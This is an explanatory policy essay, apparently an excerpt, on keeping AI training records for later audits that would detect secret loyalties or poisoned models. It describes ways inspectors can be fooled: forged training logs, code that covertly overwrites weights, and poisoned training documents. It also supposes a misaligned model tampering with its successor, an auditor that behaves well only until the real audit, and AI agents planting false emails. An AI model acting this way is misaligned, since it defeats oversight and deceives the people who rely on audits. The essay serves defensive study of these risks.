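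Random checks are much more likely to catch large forgeries than small ones. Suppose a transcript has 1,000 segments and the inspector repeats 100. If the developer has forged 50, the chance of catching at least one is over 99%. If the developer has forged only one, where it joined two unrelated training runs, the chance is 10%. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends also checking every segment with tests that need little compute. One such test is whether the model has partly memorised the data it has just seen, as it should have.

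A determined developer could also deceive an inspector in other ways. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that researchers have forged proof-of-learning logs that passed the check and took less computation than honest training. Baker and colleagues describe a program that looks like training code but overwrites the weights with numbers hidden in the data. They suggest requiring the code to be structured like ordinary training code, with separate functions that the inspector can test.

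Shavit's own defence requires the developer to record a hash of the settings and data before training starts, when nobody can know what the later snapshots will contain. This is difficult when a model generates its own training data as it learns, which is common in reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues admit that researchers have done little testing of such defences.

A company could prepare for an audit years later by publishing one hash a day that covers all its records. *SciCheck* does something similar with a Merkle root, a single hash calculated from the hashes of many files. Anyone who later receives one of the files can check that it belongs to the set without seeing the others. But to save space, *SciCheck* keeps only the segments it has drawn for checking, so a later auditor could examine only those. The archive for *ReplayAudit* (2026), a method for auditing companies that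 fine-tune models for others, is also incomplete. It gives the hashes and locations of 172 large files but doesn't include the files, so outsiders can recalculate the reported results but can't repeat every audit.

A hash also can't show that a file was genuine when it was registered. A company could register a file full of zeros and preserve it. An outside auditor would have to confirm at the start that the file is the model the company offers to users. After that, the company could publish regular mathematical proofs that it still has the file, without revealing what is in it.

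The developer might also train a second model without declaring it. Shavit would look for such models by inspecting randomly chosen chips. For an owner of 100,000 chips, an inspector would need to check about 60 a year for a 90% chance of catching each run of around 10²⁶ operations, but about 24,000 a year to catch runs the size of GPT-3, released in 2020. Shavit says the scheme isn't meant for small runs or for fine-tuning an existing model. That is a serious gap here, because adding a secret loyalty might take only a little extra training. An auditor could partly close the gap by comparing the hash of the model in use with that of the last checkpoint in the transcript.

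### What it would cost

Storage is cheap compared with training. A commercial cloud service charges a few hundred dollars a year to store a model of several terabytes. Suppose a company spends $500 million on a training run and saves 1,000 checkpoints at $300 a year each. By the 2029 audit, storage would have cost $600,000, or about 0.1% of what the training run cost.

Repeating parts of the training costs more, about $5 million if the auditor retrained 1% of the segments. Chips also lose some time when they pause to save snapshots. Shavit thinks developers would accept a total overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%.

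An auditor might also want to see how people used the model after its release. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing this usage data for a month adds around 0.01% to the cost of running the model, though their figures imply nearly 0.02%. Even at the higher rate, two years of storage would add less than 0.5%. Privacy is a bigger obstacle than cost, because users' prompts can include medical details and business secrets. One of their suggestions is to delete the data within days if nothing looks wrong, but then a later auditor couldn't review it.

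Developers also worry about their trade secrets. Apollo Research distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from ideas that someone could pass on in a sentence. A company can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own machines and limiting how much leaves them. An auditor can't unlearn an idea, though a confidentiality agreement may help. Delay helps too, since a two-year-old training method is worth much less to a competitor. For this reason, Apollo Research suggests trying out its own assessments on old training runs.

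### What the law requires developers to keep

At the end of 2026 the law requires AI developers to keep some documents, but much less than a future audit would need. The EU's AI Act sets the longest retention period. Ku and Siddiqui explain that providers of high-risk AI systems must keep technical documentation and certain other documents for ten years after putting a system on the market. They must keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. The Act doesn't require them to keep the model itself or make sure that anyone can still run it.

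The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. General-purpose models have separate rules and aren't automatically classed as high-risk. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. These powers don't guarantee that anyone will be able to examine a model later.

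California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers and bans materially false statements about catastrophic risks. A developer that blacks out part of a published document must keep the full version for five years, which would preserve some of what the company said about its plans.

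New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will also require developers to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers, a payments industry news site. An Illinois law that takes effect at the same time is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, the law firm Morrison Foerster reports. Those audits start in 2028, so an independent auditor might check the company in the example a year before the future audit.

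None of these laws appears to require a developer to keep its checkpoints, its training data or most of its staff's communications. A company may generally delete chats in which engineers discuss a worrying test result, emails about whether to delay a release and notes of the meeting where staff made the decision. It may also delete the instructions staff give to AI agents, which do a growing share of the work. The main exception is when there is a lawsuit, and one such case brought the private records of OpenAI's founders before a court.

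Lawmakers could require AI companies to keep messages about safety decisions, as banks must keep their business messages. False statements would then be harder to make without leaving evidence, but the rule could also discourage engineers from writing frank warnings. Apollo Research proposes narrower "process reviews", for which a developer would record each time it changed a training run, what it had seen and how it responded. A reviewer could then tell whether the company had fixed the cause of a warning sign or only trained the model to stop showing it.

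### Who expects later audits to deter misconduct

Baker and colleagues give the clearest endorsement, in a footnote. They suggest that developers could save their programs securely until methods of analysis improve, "potentially deterring violations" of international agreements even if everyone knows that today's methods are unreliable. They have in mind violations that would take a long time to carry out.

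Shavit similarly argues that the risk of an unexpected test may dissuade a developer from cheating, because it has to commit to a transcript without knowing how inspectors will test it. But the inspectors in Shavit's proposal would look back only a few months.

Others make weaker claims. Apollo Research argues that its assessments would detect scheming and make developers' safety claims more credible. Banerjee and Aarne think severe legal penalties deter some insiders, but they mean the ordinary risk of prosecution. The idea that an executive in 2027 would behave better because they expected an audit in 2029 is therefore an inference. It is reasonable, because expecting an audit strongly reduced theft in Indonesian villages. But the comparison is imperfect, since an AI executive might be able to take control of the auditor and the village officials could not.

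The delay itself is a small problem. At the purchasing manager's discount rate, a penalty two years away deters 81% as much as an immediate one. Most federal crimes in the United States also have a five-year limitation period, so prosecutors would have time to act, but it is less clear what crime they would charge. Banerjee and Aarne say that the economic espionage law clearly applies only when a foreign government is involved. Prosecutors would probably use the computer fraud law in other cases, but no court seems to have decided whether it covers employees who were allowed to use the systems.

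### Control of the later auditor

Someone who plants a secret loyalty may hope to gain enough power to cancel the audit, or to choose the model that carries it out. The deterrence formula then needs a change. Write w for the chance that the plan succeeds before the audit, G for what success is worth to the executive, and S for the penalty. The executive pays the penalty only if the plan fails, so the audit deters the plan when

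w × G < (1 − w) × p × d × S

Suppose an executive whose plan fails faces an expected penalty of half of S after discounting, so that p × d is 0.5.

| Chance of success before the audit (w) | The audit deters the plan if success is worth less than |
|---|---|
| 1% | 49.5 × S |
| 10% | 4.5 × S |
| 50% | 0.5 × S |

With these invented numbers, the audit deters someone with little chance of success, unless they value power enormously. It does much less to deter someone with a 50% chance. Future auditing is therefore weakest against the people who could do the most harm, such as the head of a company whose model is far ahead of everyone else's. It works better against false statements to regulators, which may bring in money but don't put anyone in charge of the auditor.

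Governments have a similar conflict of interest. Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that every US institution now able to evaluate frontier models belongs to the executive branch. Those institutions have good reasons to check whether a model is loyal to a company or a foreign state, but no incentive to check whether it is loyal to the executive branch itself.

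Giving copies of the records to several parties, such as a court, a regulator and a university, makes the records less likely to be lost or withheld, but each copy gives a thief another chance to steal the model. A company can reduce both risks by encrypting the records, giving every party the encrypted files, and splitting the key into three parts, any two of which will open them. If each party independently has a 10% chance of losing or withholding its part and a 10% chance of leaking it, there is a 2.8% chance that the records can't be opened and a 2.8% chance that they are exposed, compared with 10% for each if one party held everything.

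| Arrangement | Chance that the auditor can't read the records | Chance that they leak |
|---|---|---|
| One party has a full copy | 10% | 10% |
| Three parties each have a full copy | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Any two of three key parts open the records | 2.8% | 2.8% |

These figures assume that the parties fail independently. If one government can pressure all three, splitting the key adds little protection, so at least one part should probably be held in another country.

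The auditor also needs to be independent. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) discuss an AI system, trusted by rival countries, that could examine a model and report only whether the model passed, without revealing secrets. They warn that this depends on favourable progress in AI. A simpler arrangement would have several models from competing developers examine the same records, with people investigating any disagreement.

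Punishment after the event also does nothing for people already harmed. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a poisoned coding agent that writes subtly insecure software for nine months before its developer notices. By then, companies and governments can't tell which of their programs are safe, and an audit after two years would come even later.

Early review would help with both problems, because it limits the harm and gives a plot less time to succeed, which lowers w. Apollo Research wants outside assessors to examine checkpoints during training, which needn't delay a release. Assessors could start by sending the developer a fixed set of tests to run itself. That would be easy to start, but Apollo Research considers direct access to the checkpoints more useful, because assessors could then adapt their tests to what they find. The developer would still keep its records for 2029, when a better model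 could look for whatever the early review missed.

### Unreliable auditors and planted evidence

A 2029 model may be more capable than today's but still make mistakes. Suppose it reads a billion training documents, finds all 250 poisoned ones and wrongly flags one in every million of the others. It would report about 1,250 documents, of which about 1,000 would not be poisoned. To test a suspicious batch, the auditor could retrain from the checkpoint saved before it, leave the batch out and see whether the favouritism disappears. If it did, that would be much stronger evidence than the auditor's classification of a document.

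The auditor might also be disloyal. Banerjee and Aarne worry that a misaligned model could tamper with the training of its successor, since AI companies already use their models for research. If the 2027 model had helped build the 2029 auditor, it might have passed on its loyalty. Outsiders could test for this by training some models with known loyalties, mixing them with ordinary ones and counting how many the auditor finds. An auditor that detected the test could still behave well until the real audit, so auditing with models from different developers remains important.

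People or AI systems might also plant evidence. An AI agent with access to staff accounts, or a colleague with a grudge, could send an incriminating email in an engineer's name or buy something improper with a company card. Hashes protect a record only once the company has registered it. They would stop someone from inserting a false email into the 2027 archive in 2028, but not from sending one in 2027, an hour before the system calculated that day's hash.

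Investigators should therefore compare an email with records from other systems, such as logins and entry to the building. A personnel department may not do this, because its usual job is to protect the company from lawsuits, and it can dismiss people without proving much. A company's safety team might take the possibility of a false record more seriously. False records also become harder to dispute over time, since an engineer accused in 2029 may not remember where they were on a Tuesday in 2027. The company could let staff check each month what the archive attributes to them, while they can still correct it.

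The possibility of planted evidence also helps guilty people, because they can claim that somebody framed them. The deterrent weakens if investigators believe too many of these claims, because fewer guilty people face a penalty, and also if they believe too few, because more innocent people do.

### Silence, whistleblowers and self-reporting

Staff who know about a future audit may stop writing things down. That would do little to hide a secret loyalty, but could hide who ordered it. It could also leave the company with no record of why it skipped a test.

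People can testify about things they never wrote down. Suppose ten people know about a secret loyalty and each has a 5% chance a year of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it within two years is 64%, but if only two people know, it is 19%. Baker and colleagues similarly say that whistleblower programmes depend on the number and loyalty of accomplices. If AI agents can do most of the work of planting a loyalty, fewer people will need to know about it.

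Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to encourage reports. Companies could regularly send employees to an office that the inspectors control, with every visit lasting the same time so that nobody can tell who reported something. Inspectors could also pay rewards, as the SEC does. It gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their tips lead to, and awarded about $600 million in 2023. To discourage false accusations, inspectors could pay only for reports they can independently confirm.

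A lower penalty for people who confess would give those who have already broken the rules an alternative to destroying the archive. If such a person expects a penalty of 0.5S from the audit, a penalty of 0.2S for confessing would make it worthwhile to come forward. But anyone planning misconduct could count on the same offer, which would reduce the deterrent to 0.2S. Limiting the offer to the first person who reports would preserve more of the deterrent, because no accomplice could be sure of being first.

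### Sealed logs

A separate proposal is to encrypt the logs of conversations with AI systems so that only a much later and more powerful system could read them. Companies now delete some of these logs to protect users' privacy. Supporters of the proposal argue that AI systems may have interests, and that losing the log of a conversation could be something like dying for a chatbot. If a benevolent superintelligence came to exist, it could open the logs and perhaps continue those conversations or merge the memories into another mind. Supporters also hope that preserving the logs would give future AI systems less reason to misbehave.

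A company could seal a log by splitting the key between organisations that agree not to combine their parts, or by hiding the parts at random places on the ocean floor. It could also use a puzzle that takes far more energy to solve than humanity now produces in a decade. One objection to the puzzle is that a later civilisation might have better uses for that much energy. An objection to sealing logs at all is that people need to read them now to notice when an AI system is misbehaving.

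This proposal is meant to protect AI systems' interests, and its supporters haven't argued for using it to deter human misconduct. The logs might well contain evidence of misconduct, for instance if an executive had asked a model to help hide a test result. But if nobody could open them for thirty years, the executive would discount the penalty to about 4% of its full size, and any limitation period would probably have expired. Users who had done nothing wrong might also say less if they knew their private conversations would be kept.

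A seal that looks safe for thirty years might fail in five, judging by the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in widely used cryptography. A company would deter misconduct better by sealing its staff's conversations with AI systems for two or three years and giving parts of the key to a court and an independent auditor.
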